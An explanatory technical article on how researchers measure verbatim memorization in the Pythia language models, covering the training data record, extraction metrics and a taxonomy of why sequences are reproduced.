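# Studying how language models memorize text, using Pythia's known training sequences

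## The Pythia models and their training record

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Most of what a model learns is general, such as grammar, common facts, and how a Python function usually continues. But a model can also reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorization. Studying memorization requires knowing which text the model was trained on, and for most large models nobody outside the developer knows this. Pythia is an exception because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released this family of models in 2023 together with the training data, the order of the data, and copies of every model from throughout training.

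Exact reproduction matters for privacy, copyright and science. Training data contain personal details, and a model that reproduces them exposes them to anyone who finds the right prompt. Developers also train on protected works, and a model that outputs pages of a novel raises a copyright question that one that can give only a vague account of the plot does not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a scientific puzzle. Developers often pass over the data only once, so one would expect any single text to have almost no effect on the model, yet models can reproduce whole sequences.

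### Basic terms

A model takes text in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Given a run of tokens, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training is next-token prediction: the training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and changes the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. The loss measures how badly the model did. For a text of $T$ tokens it is the average

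$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Very low loss on a passage hints at memorization, but only hints, since any competent model has low loss on a list of consecutive numbers.

Generating text with a language model requires a method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, appends it to the text, and repeats. Memorization researchers favour it because the same prompt gives the same continuation each time.

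At each training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to lower that loss. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights after a given step.

The Pythia models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at position 40 can retrieve information from position 12, which helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities. In the older transformer design, each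 layer's MLP runs after the attention heads and uses their output, but in Pythia the two run in parallel on the same input.

### The suite and the Pile

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights).

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
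| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 |

Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps after that. None of the other model suites that Biderman and colleagues compared offered more than 30 checkpoints for all of its models. All sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so one can compare how the 70M and 12B models handle a particular paragraph a few hundred steps after training on it.

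The training data come from the Pile, 825 GiB of English text that Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled from 22 sources, many of them academic or professional (*The Pile*). Biderman and colleagues trained each model size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. To find duplicates, they used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing. MinHash treats each document as a set of short fragments and reduces that set to a brief signature. Two signatures agree roughly as much as their documents overlap. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups likely matches, so they didn't have to compare every pair. With a similarity threshold of 0.87, deduplication reduced the data from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

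Pythia's deduplicated training data still contains repeated passages. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) describes two techniques: approximate matching of full documents, and exact matching of substrings, which finds passages repeated in documents that otherwise differ. The Pythia team used only document matching. A software licence at the top of ten thousand different source files therefore remains in the data ten thousand times, and licences are the kind of text that models recite.

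EleutherAI has since added 14M and 31M models to the suite on request. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each size up to 410M nine more times on the standard Pile, with new starting weights and newly composed batches. Researchers can use these extra runs to check whether a finding about one sequence is an accident of one run.

### What the record makes possible

Pythia's training record lets researchers look up whether a text was in the training data. Without such a record, they have to infer this from the model's output. Biderman and colleagues, for example, report in a footnote that they discovered the Pile was part of the training data of Jurassic-1, a commercial model, by extracting text through its public interface, and then confirmed it privately with the developers.

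The record also shows when the model saw each sequence during training. If a sequence first appears in the 48,829th batch, that occurrence cannot have influenced any earlier checkpoint. If the checkpoint at step 48,000 still completes the text perfectly, either another copy of the text appeared earlier or the text is predictable enough for the model to work out. Researchers can check both explanations. They cannot make this comparison if a model's training data is hidden or only its final weights are available.

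The bookkeeping is simple. A training sequence is a block of 2,048 tokens, and each step uses 1,024 of them, or 2,097,152 tokens. Over 143,000 steps that makes 146,432,000 sequences and 299,892,736,000 tokens. Counting from zero, sequence number $i$ belongs to batch

$$k = \lfloor i / 1024 \rfloor,$$

at position $i - 1024k$ within it. For $i = 50{,}000{,}000$ the division gives 48,828.125, so the sequence sits at position 128 of batch 48,828, which is the 48,829th step because the first batch has number 0. The last checkpoint without it is the one at 48,000 and the first with it the one at 49,000. By then the model has gone through another 171 updates on other text. The two checkpoints differ by a thousand updates, only one of which involved the sequence, so a before-and-after comparison needs some control for general improvement.

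### The second pass over the deduplicated data

The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, which last until roughly step 98,700 at about 2.1 million tokens a step. The remaining 44,300 steps repeat earlier text. Lesci and colleagues put the end of the first pass at step 95,000. The published training configuration may explain the difference, because it assigns 96.9 percent of the data to training and the rest to validation and testing, and 96.9 percent of 98,700 is about 95,600. But it is doubtful that this split took effect, because EleutherAI's instructions for repeating the training use the same file for training, validation and testing.

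The order of the second pass is a bigger problem. Biderman and colleagues write of an "epoch boundary" (an epoch is one full pass) and suggest comparing models from just before and just after it, which only makes sense if the first pass finishes before the second begins. But the loading code appears to mix the passes. In EleutherAI's *gpt2_dataset.py* (2024), a later copy of the loader from the GPT-NeoX training library, the program calculates how many passes it needs, lists every document that many times, and shuffles the whole list. It then cuts the result into sequences and shuffles those too.

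If the 2023 loader worked the same way, the run would have used 72 percent of the roughly 202 million sequences in two passes over the data. Any given stretch of text would have about a 52 percent chance of appearing twice, a 40 percent chance of appearing once and an 8 percent chance of never appearing. By step 98,700, about a quarter of the text would have appeared twice and another quarter not at all. If the passes were strictly successive, all of the text would instead have appeared once by that step, and about 45 percent would appear again later.

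Lesci asked on the project's GitHub page how to identify the repeated part, and the question was still open in the list preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*. Researchers can answer it using the loader's index files for the deduplicated data, which Lesci has published on the pietrolesci dataset page and which record the document each sequence draws on. If document numbers recur within, say, the first 50,000 steps, the passes are mixed. Anyone who treats the early steps as free of repeats should run this check first. It has to compare documents or stretches of text rather than whole sequences, since a repeated document will usually start at a different place in its sequence.

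### Rebuilding the batches

EleutherAI distributes the training data, already tokenized and in training order, as two "pre-shuffled" datasets, one standard and one deduplicated. Its README, copied in full on Ecosyste.ms, explains how to read them. A researcher downloads the pieces, joins them with `unshard_memmap.py`, copies the index file alongside, and runs `batch_viewer.py` with a first and last step. The output is an array with one row per training sequence. The standard version comes in 30 GB pieces, as the file list of EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* shows, and totals about 600 GB. One user reported that the viewer cut off the last batch of the requested range, so counting the rows is a useful check.

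The deduplicated data are easier to use because Lesci has repackaged them as 143 files of 1,000 batches each. Each file holds what a model trained on between two consecutive regular checkpoints. Sequence 50,000,000, for example, is in `train-049000.parquet`. Each row includes its batch number, and researchers can query the files over the network without downloading them. EleutherAI also offers the deduplicated documents as they were before the loader cut them into sequences, but these are needed only to retrain a model.

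Each row has 2,049 tokens, not 2,048, because the first 2,048 are the input and the last 2,048 are the targets, shifted by one place. Hailey Schoelkopf, one of the Pythia paper's two lead authors, explained this in reply to prakharg24 (2023), in the GitHub discussion *Batch Viewer*. Schoelkopf also explained that the loader joins documents end to end and cuts the result at fixed intervals, so a row often starts in the middle of one document and runs on into another.

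According to Schoelkopf, a special end-of-document token separates the documents. Several users searched the deduplicated files and could not find it. In *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, markschoene reports that the lowest token number found was 2, while the separator is number 0. Lesci understands that the Pythia runs had no separator either. If so, a training sequence can move from one document to an unrelated one with nothing to mark the boundary, and a prompt taken from the start of a sequence may well begin mid-sentence.

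As of 2026, the raw Pile has become hard to obtain from its makers. The official repository, EleutherAI's *pile*, holds a loading script and a description but no data, and the data library of Oumi (2025) marks the dataset as deprecated. The tokenized versions are easier to obtain. EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, which supplies the data orders for the PolyPythias runs, directs users to both pre-shuffled datasets. The model card of *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, which accompanies a 2026 conference paper, lists the deduplicated Pile, streamed, as its training data. The tokenized files don't label the source of each text, so a researcher who wants to know whether a sequence came from arXiv or GitHub has to turn the tokens back into text and judge by the content.

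### Practical traps

The most common mistake is probably to count a phrase's occurrences in the whole Pile instead of in the data a model had trained on. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens and the models trained on 300 billion, so about a tenth of it was never used. A phrase that occurs 50 times in the Pile may have occurred 44 times in training, and far fewer times by step 20,000. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count with the released data loaders.

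The Pythia suite also exists in two versions, which can cause confusion. EleutherAI retrained all the models in early 2023 to remove some inconsistencies, but still hosts the old ones with "v0" in their names, such as *pythia-12b-deduped-v0*. In v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large and trained for 71,500 steps. EleutherAI then relabelled their checkpoints so that the same label marks the same number of training tokens in every model, which means "step1000" of the old 1.4B model is actually step 500. The old 6.9B and 12B models also ended training with a learning rate of zero, while the current ones end at a tenth of the maximum. Graphs that combine results from both versions need a note about these differences.

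Pythia Paths, an independent note on the released files, reports that until late February 2026 the repositories called `pythia-14m` and `pythia-31m` held models trained on the deduplicated Pile, although their names indicated the standard version. It also notes that the 6.9B and 12B models were randomly initialized in a different way from the smaller ones, which makes comparisons across sizes slightly less reliable.

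The 2.8B models have the worst problems. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* restarted the deduplicated 2.8B model from its initial checkpoint, on both the standard and the deduplicated data, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 with the standard data and 2.63 with the deduplicated data. In a control with the 70M model, the deduplicated data came closer, as expected: the distances after 1,000 steps were 113 with the deduplicated data and 122 with the standard data. The author considers this convincing but not conclusive evidence that "2.8b-deduped" was trained on the standard Pile. The 2.8B differences are small, but they are in the same direction in every comparison, so it would be rash to treat that model as deduplicated. The published files of the standard 2.8B model were also corrupt,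 with weights that largely duplicated those of the deduplicated model. EleutherAI was repairing them when the author wrote. These problems alone may explain an odd result at 2.8B in a study that compares model sizes.

A checkpoint is not always enough to resume training. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to compute each update. Without these averages, the first steps after a restart differ from those of the original run. According to the README, these optimizer states are available only for the final step, and researchers can write in to request the others. *Pythia Paths* found many more online in 2026, though coverage was uneven. It recommends testing them before use by replaying one step and checking whether the loss and resulting weights match the original.

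## Measuring which training sequences a model reproduces

Researchers know which texts a Pythia model was trained on, so they can test whether it reproduces a text by giving it the opening and comparing its continuation with the original. Whether the text counts as memorized depends on the lengths of the opening and continuation, the method for choosing each token, and how much error the researcher allows. These choices can change the measured memorization rate several times over, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing them.

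### Extractability and the memorization score

The usual standard is k-extractability. A string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it exactly from a prompt of the k tokens that came before it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set k to 32 and required the next 32 tokens to match. They also used a graded measure, the memorization score, which is the share of continuation tokens that match. For a prompt of $M$ tokens and a continuation of $N$ tokens it is

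$$\text{score}(M,N)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(S_{M+i}=G_{M+i}),$$

where $S$ is the training text, $G$ is the model's greedy output, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. A score of 1 means that the text is extractable.

One of the paper's invented examples has the prompt "The patient name is" and the true continuation "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." The model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7.

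The comparison goes position by position, so one extra word can lower the score sharply. In another example, the model gets three tokens right, then rephrases slightly and adds a word. Four later words are correct but appear one place late, and the score is 0.3. A reader would probably rate that output as a closer copy.

A score of 1 also doesn't show whether the model trained on many copies of a text or could predict it without them, so researchers have to check that separately.

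### The full search

Biderman and colleagues ran this test on every training sequence, but to save compute they used only the first 64 tokens of each, 32 as prompt and 32 as continuation. Running text through a model without changing its weights (a forward pass) takes about a third as much compute as training on that text. Testing all the training data in full would therefore take about a third of the compute of the original training run, and repeating this for seven checkpoints per model would take more than twice as much compute as training the model. The first 64 tokens are one thirty-second of each sequence, so testing only those takes about 1 percent of the training compute per checkpoint.

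The resulting list contains only the 32-extractable samples found at the start of a training sequence, although *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as containing all the 32-extractable samples from the Pile. A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 1,985 overlapping stretches of 64 tokens, and the search tested only the first. If someone's email address sits halfway through a sequence, its absence from the list is no evidence that the model cannot reproduce it.

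Testing only the first 64 tokens of each sequence matters less when estimating an overall rate. Training sequences start at arbitrary points in documents, so the tested stretches are close to a random sample of the Pile. The 32-token prompt also supplies all the text that preceded tokens 33 to 64 during training. A stretch from the middle of a sequence would have had up to 2,000 tokens of additional context, most of which a 32-token prompt would leave out.

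The list is public as EleutherAI's *pythia-memorized-evals*, a table with between 10 and 100 million rows. Biderman and colleagues put the 12B model's share at 1.62 percent of all sequences, or about 2.37 million of 146.4 million. Totals for the smaller models follow from the precision and recall that they report for a different purpose, predicting the 12B model's list from a smaller model's. Precision is the overlap of the two lists divided by the length of the smaller model's list. Recall is the same overlap divided by the length of the 12B model's list. Hence

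$$\frac{N_{\text{small}}}{N_{12\text{B}}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For the 70M model this gives 0.197 / 0.956 = 0.206, so its list is about a fifth as long as the 12B model's. The same calculation applies to the other sizes. The counts below are estimates, accurate to within perhaps a few percent.

| Model | Estimated memorized sequences, standard Pile | Share of all sequences | Relative to 12B, standard | Relative to 12B, deduplicated |
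|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 490,000 | 0.33% | 21% | 23% |
| 160M | 720,000 | 0.49% | 30% | 32% |
| 410M | 1,010,000 | 0.69% | 43% | 45% |
| 1B | 1,300,000 | 0.89% | 55% | 57% |
| 1.4B | 1,420,000 | 0.97% | 60% | 58% |
| 2.8B | 1,720,000 | 1.17% | 72% | 74% |
| 6.9B | 2,130,000 | 1.46% | 90% | 91% |
| 12B | 2,370,000 | 1.62% | 100% | 100% |

The last column compares each deduplicated model with the deduplicated 12B model. Biderman and colleagues report that deduplicated models memorized slightly less overall, and they suspect that the extra half pass over the data cancelled part of the benefit of deduplication.

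Two of the files need care. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160M model because its list was an outlier, and they could not tell whether the cause was a bug or something real. The number of sequences in the file looks ordinary, so the problem is probably which sequences it contains. EleutherAI also later uploaded a file named "deduped.1b.new", which looks like a correction to the deduplicated 1B list. The deduplicated 1B and 1.4B models are suspiciously close in the table (57 and 58 percent), and anyone comparing them should check which 1B file they have.

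### Model size, prompt length and continuation length

Pythia's 12B model has 171 times as many parameters as its 70M model and memorizes about five times as many sequences. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared six families of models in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* and found that memorization rises nearly log-linearly with model size within each family. Rates differ between families by up to a factor of 100, so a model's size alone is not enough to predict its rate.

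Within Pythia, growth slows as models get larger. By the estimates above, doubling the model's size adds about 39 percent to the list between 70M and 160M, but about 14 percent between 6.9B and 12B. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) also found a smaller increase from 2.8B to 12B than from 70M to 2.8B, and took it as a sign of a maximum capacity. Their comparison is weak evidence because the lower range covers a 40-fold increase in size and the upper range about a fourfold one. The slowdown per doubling is better evidence that growth is slowing, but neither result shows that there is a maximum.

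Longer prompts make more text extractable. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024), the number of fully reproduced sequences rose almost exponentially with prompt length, and more steeply in larger models. A sequence missing from the 32-token list may therefore appear on a 100-token list, so "not memorized" means only that the model did not reproduce the sequence from the prompt tested. Sequences already on the list can often be reproduced from fewer than 32 tokens. Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest prompt that still produced the whole continuation, and for Pythia it was often half the original length or less. This minimum fell with model size up to 6.9B and was about the same at 12B.

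Requiring longer continuations to match shortens the list of memorized sequences, though with diminishing effect. Going from 32 to 48 tokens removed more sequences than going from 64 to 96. Chen and colleagues saw larger drops in larger models and concluded that their memorization is less robust. But larger models start with more memorized sequences, and results from Biderman and colleagues suggest that smaller models lose a larger share of theirs. When they doubled the number of tokens that had to match, the 70M model's list fell from 21 to 15 percent of the size of the 12B model's, as calculated from the ratio of recall to precision.

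### What an all-or-nothing criterion does to the numbers

Any change that makes a model slightly worse at everything can look like a large loss of memory. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of 32 correct tokens in a row is $p^{32}$, which is 97 percent at $p = 0.999$, 52 percent at 0.98 and 19 percent at 0.95. If $p$ falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the model still gets only one token in twenty wrong, but four fifths of the sequences that counted as memorized no longer do.

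The same effect works in the other direction during training, where a graph of extractability alone would show most of the learning much too late. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed sequences that Pythia-1B reproduces at the end of training. By step 10,000, the model picked the right token more than 80 percent of the time in these sequences, almost twice as often as in the comparison texts. Yet halfway through training, at around step 70,000, slightly under half of the sequences were 32-extractable.

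Token-level accuracy avoids this problem. The program gives the model the true text up to each position, records whether its top choice for the next token is correct, and then moves on with the true token whatever the model chose. This is called teacher forcing. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) ranks Pile documents in this way, and the memorized group averages 0.980 against 0.353 for matched controls. If errors were independent, 0.980 would mean that only half of such texts pass a strict 32-token test. The figure for the controls matters too. A model gets about a third of the tokens right in text that it has not memorized, so a partial score is hard to interpret without a baseline. (The memorized group has only 30 sequences, and 28 of them come from GitHub, where ordinary text is quite predictable anyway.)

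Ranking the documents by loss instead would fill the list with predictable boilerplate, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* points out.

Independent errors describe real models poorly, though assuming them helps show the danger of the threshold. Biderman and colleagues had expected scores to fall off roughly exponentially, as they would if a model had one constant rate of success per token. Instead, the 12B model's scores have a large spike at exactly 1. Some spike is inevitable, because 1 is the highest possible score and longer matches receive it too, but a constant rate cannot explain one this large. For 1.62 percent of all sequences to match for 32 tokens, $p$ would have to be about 0.88, and then only 1.6 percent of those sequences would match for another 32. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the typical memorized sequence continues well beyond the cut-off.

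A mixture is more realistic, with many texts on which the model soon goes wrong and a few on which it almost never does. Chen and colleagues found this shape in all six families in their 2026 comparison, with most scores near 0 and a sharp spike at 1. Errors also come in blocks. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that in sequences with a score of about one half, the correct tokens were mostly in the first half. This is expected with greedy decoding, because after a wrong token the model continues from its own mistake.

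A researcher can often learn more from the length of a match than from the score. If a model reproduces 33 tokens of one text and 500 of another before making an error, both texts score 1 on the standard test. The simplest way to measure length is to count the tokens the model gets right before its first error. A variant takes the longest matching stretch anywhere in the output, so an early error doesn't end the count. Measuring length takes more computation because the model has to keep generating, and a long match in a list of numbers is still weak evidence of memorization.

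### Listed sequences that fail a second test

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues reported that, across model sizes, they could not confirm 32-extractability for around 10 to 20 percent of the sequences they sampled from the public list. They had excluded code and repetitive text, so the failures concern mostly natural language. The percentage is rough because they studied 64 memorized sequences per model.

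They suspect small numerical differences. A graphics processor adds up many numbers with limited precision, and the last digits of the result depend on the hardware and software. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can swap their order, and everything generated after that may differ. Low precision makes near-ties more common. Chen and colleagues used half-precision (16-bit) numbers in their 2024 tests and note that the earlier Pythia evaluation did too.

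The size of the discrepancy fits this explanation. If each token has a 1 in 200 chance of coming out differently, 15 percent of 32-token continuations will contain at least one changed token. Eichin and colleagues found that only a small fraction of tokens was affected. An outdated or faulty file could produce the same discrepancy for one model, but probably not for all of them. Eichin and colleagues don't think the discrepancy undermines their analysis, but they question whether strict 32-extractability is a robust definition.

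Listed sequences that fail to reproduce are a serious problem for studies that use them as test material. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) takes about 10,000 sequences from a set of 32-extractable Pile text and measures how changes to the prompt affect Pythia's output. If a sequence already fails with the original prompt, its failure would be mistaken for an effect of the change. Before starting, researchers can rerun the list on their own machines and keep only the sequences that still reproduce. One teacher-forced pass is enough, because a greedy continuation matches the training text if and only if the model's top choice is correct at every position.

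### The probability of extraction

Greedy decoding is convenient for research, but most people who use a language model get sampled output, in which the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The question then becomes how likely a text is to appear. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, answer it by multiplying the probabilities of the true tokens:

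$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T} \Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}),$$

where the prompt is the first $a$ tokens of the text $z$ and the continuation has $T$ tokens. The chance of seeing the text at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least $p$. Nobody has to generate anything $n$ times, because one forward pass gives $p_z$ and the formula does the rest. On 250 Wikipedia passages, they checked the formula against 1,000 actual generations each from Pythia 6.9B, and the two agreed.

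Greedy decoding can miss a memorized text. In one example, Pythia 12B gets the first 36 tokens of a continuation right, but the true next token ranks second, so greedy decoding picks a different one and never returns to the memorized text. If it had picked the true token, every later token of the text would have ranked first. Sampling has a 16.2 percent chance of producing the complete text on each attempt, so the chance of producing it at least once is about even after four attempts and over 90 percent after 14.

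Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Pile's Enron collection, using 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.76 percent of the continuations with Pythia 1B, 1.3 percent with 2.8B and 3.07 percent with 12B. With unlimited sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each position, the rates reached 9.04 percent for 2.8B and 16.07 percent for 12B. They can't go higher because a continuation with even one token outside the top 40 has probability zero.

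Those upper limits are not good estimates of how much a model has memorized. They include texts that would take an impractical number of attempts to produce. For the 2.8B model, even 500,000 attempts per email gave only 4.4 percent of the Enron emails a 90 percent chance of appearing. With so many attempts, a model might also produce a text by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that was not used in training. After 500,000 attempts, 0.3 percent had a 90 percent chance of appearing, less than a tenth of the rate for the Enron emails. This suggests that luck explains little of the Enron result, although emails from a spam dataset and company correspondence may not be equally predictable.

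The greedy rate can overstate how much text a person would extract in only a few attempts. If an email counts as reproduced only when it has at least a 50 percent chance of appearing, sampling from the 2.8B model takes more than 17 attempts per email to match its greedy rate of 1.3 percent. The choice of measure can also change which model appears to reproduce more. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

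### Near-verbatim extraction

A copy with one changed comma fails all of the strict tests above, although it would matter just as much to a novelist or to someone whose address it contains. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small Hamming or Levenshtein distance of the true one. Hamming distance counts the positions at which the tokens differ. Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so a single extra word counts as one edit and doesn't cause mismatches at the positions after it.

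For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the language model Llama 1 13B gives the exact continuation a probability of 14.3 percent. Greedy decoding produces a close variant instead, which has a probability of 14.8 percent, and another close variant has 6.7 percent. The passage therefore fails a test that requires the greedy output to match exactly, even though the model has at least a 35.8 percent chance of generating the exact continuation or a close variant.

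With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token continuation has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Estimating their total probability by random sampling can take about 100,000 generations per sequence. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial continuations at once and drops the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds gives a guaranteed minimum for the total, using about as much computation as 20 generations. On Wikipedia text, counting near-copies this way raised the share of extractable sequences for OLMo 2 32B, an open model from another developer, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. Some sequences with no risk of exact extraction had a near-verbatim extraction risk above 85 percent.

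### Extraction without the training data

All of these tests start from the true beginning, or prefix, of a training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses "discoverable" for text that a model reproduces from its true prefix, and "extractable" for text that someone can obtain without access to the training data. Under these definitions, Pythia's "k-extractable" sequences are discoverable.

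To measure what an outsider could extract from a model, researchers generate a large amount of text and check how much of it appears in known training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) does this for Pythia and other models, generating 1 billion tokens per model and looking for 50-token matches. It counts distinct strings, so repeated copies of the same licence text don't inflate the total. The counts range from several hundred thousand to several million per model and are higher for larger models.

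Such counts are minimums, often far below the true total. With 500 times as much generated text, GPT-Neo 6B yielded over 30 million distinct strings, nearly ten times the lower bound projected from the smaller run. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis, compares that model with Pythia 1.4B. Pythia yielded fewer distinct strings, and new ones became scarce sooner. But Pythia 1.4B is less than a quarter of the size, so the comparison can't show whether Pythia models reproduce less training text than GPT-Neo models of the same size.

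A greedy test with true prefixes and a fixed prompt length doesn't give a safe upper limit on what an outsider could extract, because longer prompts and repeated sampling both bring out text that the test misses. According to the survey, some researchers nevertheless treat the rate with true prefixes as that limit. The rate also can't be compared directly with an outsider's results, because it is a share of the training sequences tested, while the outsider's results are a number of strings found in a given amount of output.

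### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a larger or later model reproduce more of the same data? | 32-extractability | Keep the prompt, continuation and numerical precision fixed |
| When does a text become familiar, or how much has a change to the model weakened it? | Token-level accuracy under teacher forcing | Compare with similar text that the model has not memorized |
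| How much of a passage can the model continue? | Length up to the first error, or longest matching stretch | Simple patterns also give long matches |
| How likely is a user to receive a particular private string? | Probability of extraction under sampling | State the sampling method and number of attempts |
| Does a model output recognizable copies of a protected work? | Near-verbatim extraction | The result depends on the permitted distance |
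| What can someone obtain without the training data? | Distinct matches in freely generated text | The count is a minimum and grows with the amount generated |

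## Sorting reproduced sequences by why they are reproduced

Pythia's list of memorized sequences includes a Bible passage with 175 exact copies in the training data, a run of numbers from 181 to 202, and a passage from a court decision with five copies. All three pass the same 32-token test, so a single memorization rate counts them together. But the numbers are predictable, and the Bible passage was repeated many times. The court passage is more worrying, because if five exposures are enough for the model to memorize legal prose, they may be enough for it to memorize someone's medical record.

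Prashanth and colleagues sorted the memorized sequences of the deduplicated Pythia models into three classes named after the ways people remember things. Recitation is the exact reproduction of a text with at least six copies in the training data. Reconstruction is the exact reproduction of a text with fewer copies that follows a simple repeating or counting pattern. Recollection covers all other memorized sequences. The same rules sort unmemorized text into "candidates" for each class, so researchers can compare memorized and unmemorized text within a class.

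### Counting copies and detecting patterns

The duplicate count refers to the continuation, the 32 tokens that the model has to produce. To find its copies, a program must compare it with every 32-token window in the training data. A row of 2,049 tokens has 2,018 such windows, which makes about 295 billion in all. Prashanth and colleagues therefore turned each window into a single number, called a hash:

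$$H(S)=\left(c_1+c_2P+c_3P^2+\dots+c_{32}P^{31}\right)\bmod\left(10^{18}+3\right),\qquad P=60{,}013,$$

where $c_1$ to $c_{32}$ are the token numbers. Identical windows always have identical hashes. This is a rolling hash: neighbouring windows share 31 tokens, so a program can update the previous number instead of starting again. When a window's hash matches that of a continuation, the program compares the actual tokens, since two different windows can occasionally share a hash.

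The count includes the passage itself, so a unique text has a count of 1. Because the count ignores the prompt, a stock phrase that follows an unusual opening counts as highly duplicated, even if the two occur together only once.

The pattern detector splits a text into numbers and other pieces, then looks for a regular period. In "28-63, 28-64, 28-65", the period is four, so every fourth piece belongs to the same series. The 28s, hyphens and commas stay constant, and the last number goes up by one. The detector tries every period up to half the length of the text. It classifies the text as incrementing if each series is either constant or an arithmetic progression, and at least one is a progression. A similar test on single characters finds text that only repeats.

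The duplicate rule takes priority over the pattern rule. One memorized passage lists the tribes of Israel, each with "12,000" after its name. Most of it is repetition, but it has seven copies, so it counts as recitation.

### Why six copies

The line at six comes from the relationship between copies and perplexity. For each duplicate count, Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexities of texts that Pythia 12B had memorized with those of texts it had not. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

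$$D(M\,\|\,N)=\sum_x M(x)\log\frac{M(x)}{N(x)},$$

where $M$ is the distribution for memorized text and $N$ the one for the rest. It is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was highest at six copies. For text with a great many copies the two distributions were almost the same, so perplexity no longer helped to tell which texts the model had memorized.

The threshold of six copies is a convention with some evidence behind it. Moving the threshold to more than one copy or more than ten generally did not improve predictions of memorization, and nothing suggests that a sixth copy changes how a model learns a text. It is also unclear how many copies in the source data a count of six represents. If the count covers every training sequence, it includes the text that the deduplicated models saw again in their extra half pass, so a passage with only three copies in the deduplicated Pile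 could reach six.

### How the classes grow

| Model (deduplicated) | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Recollection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 410M | 690,726 | 46,076 | 74,238 | 9.2% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 1.4B | 887,549 | 49,435 | 111,120 | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 | 52,416 | 161,620 | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
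| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

Recitation makes up between 84 and 88 percent of the list at every model size. From 70M to 12B parameters, the number of recollected sequences rises more than thirteenfold, while recitation rises about fourfold and reconstruction nearly doubles. The smallest model already continues simple patterns nearly as well as the largest, and larger models use their extra capacity mostly for other text.

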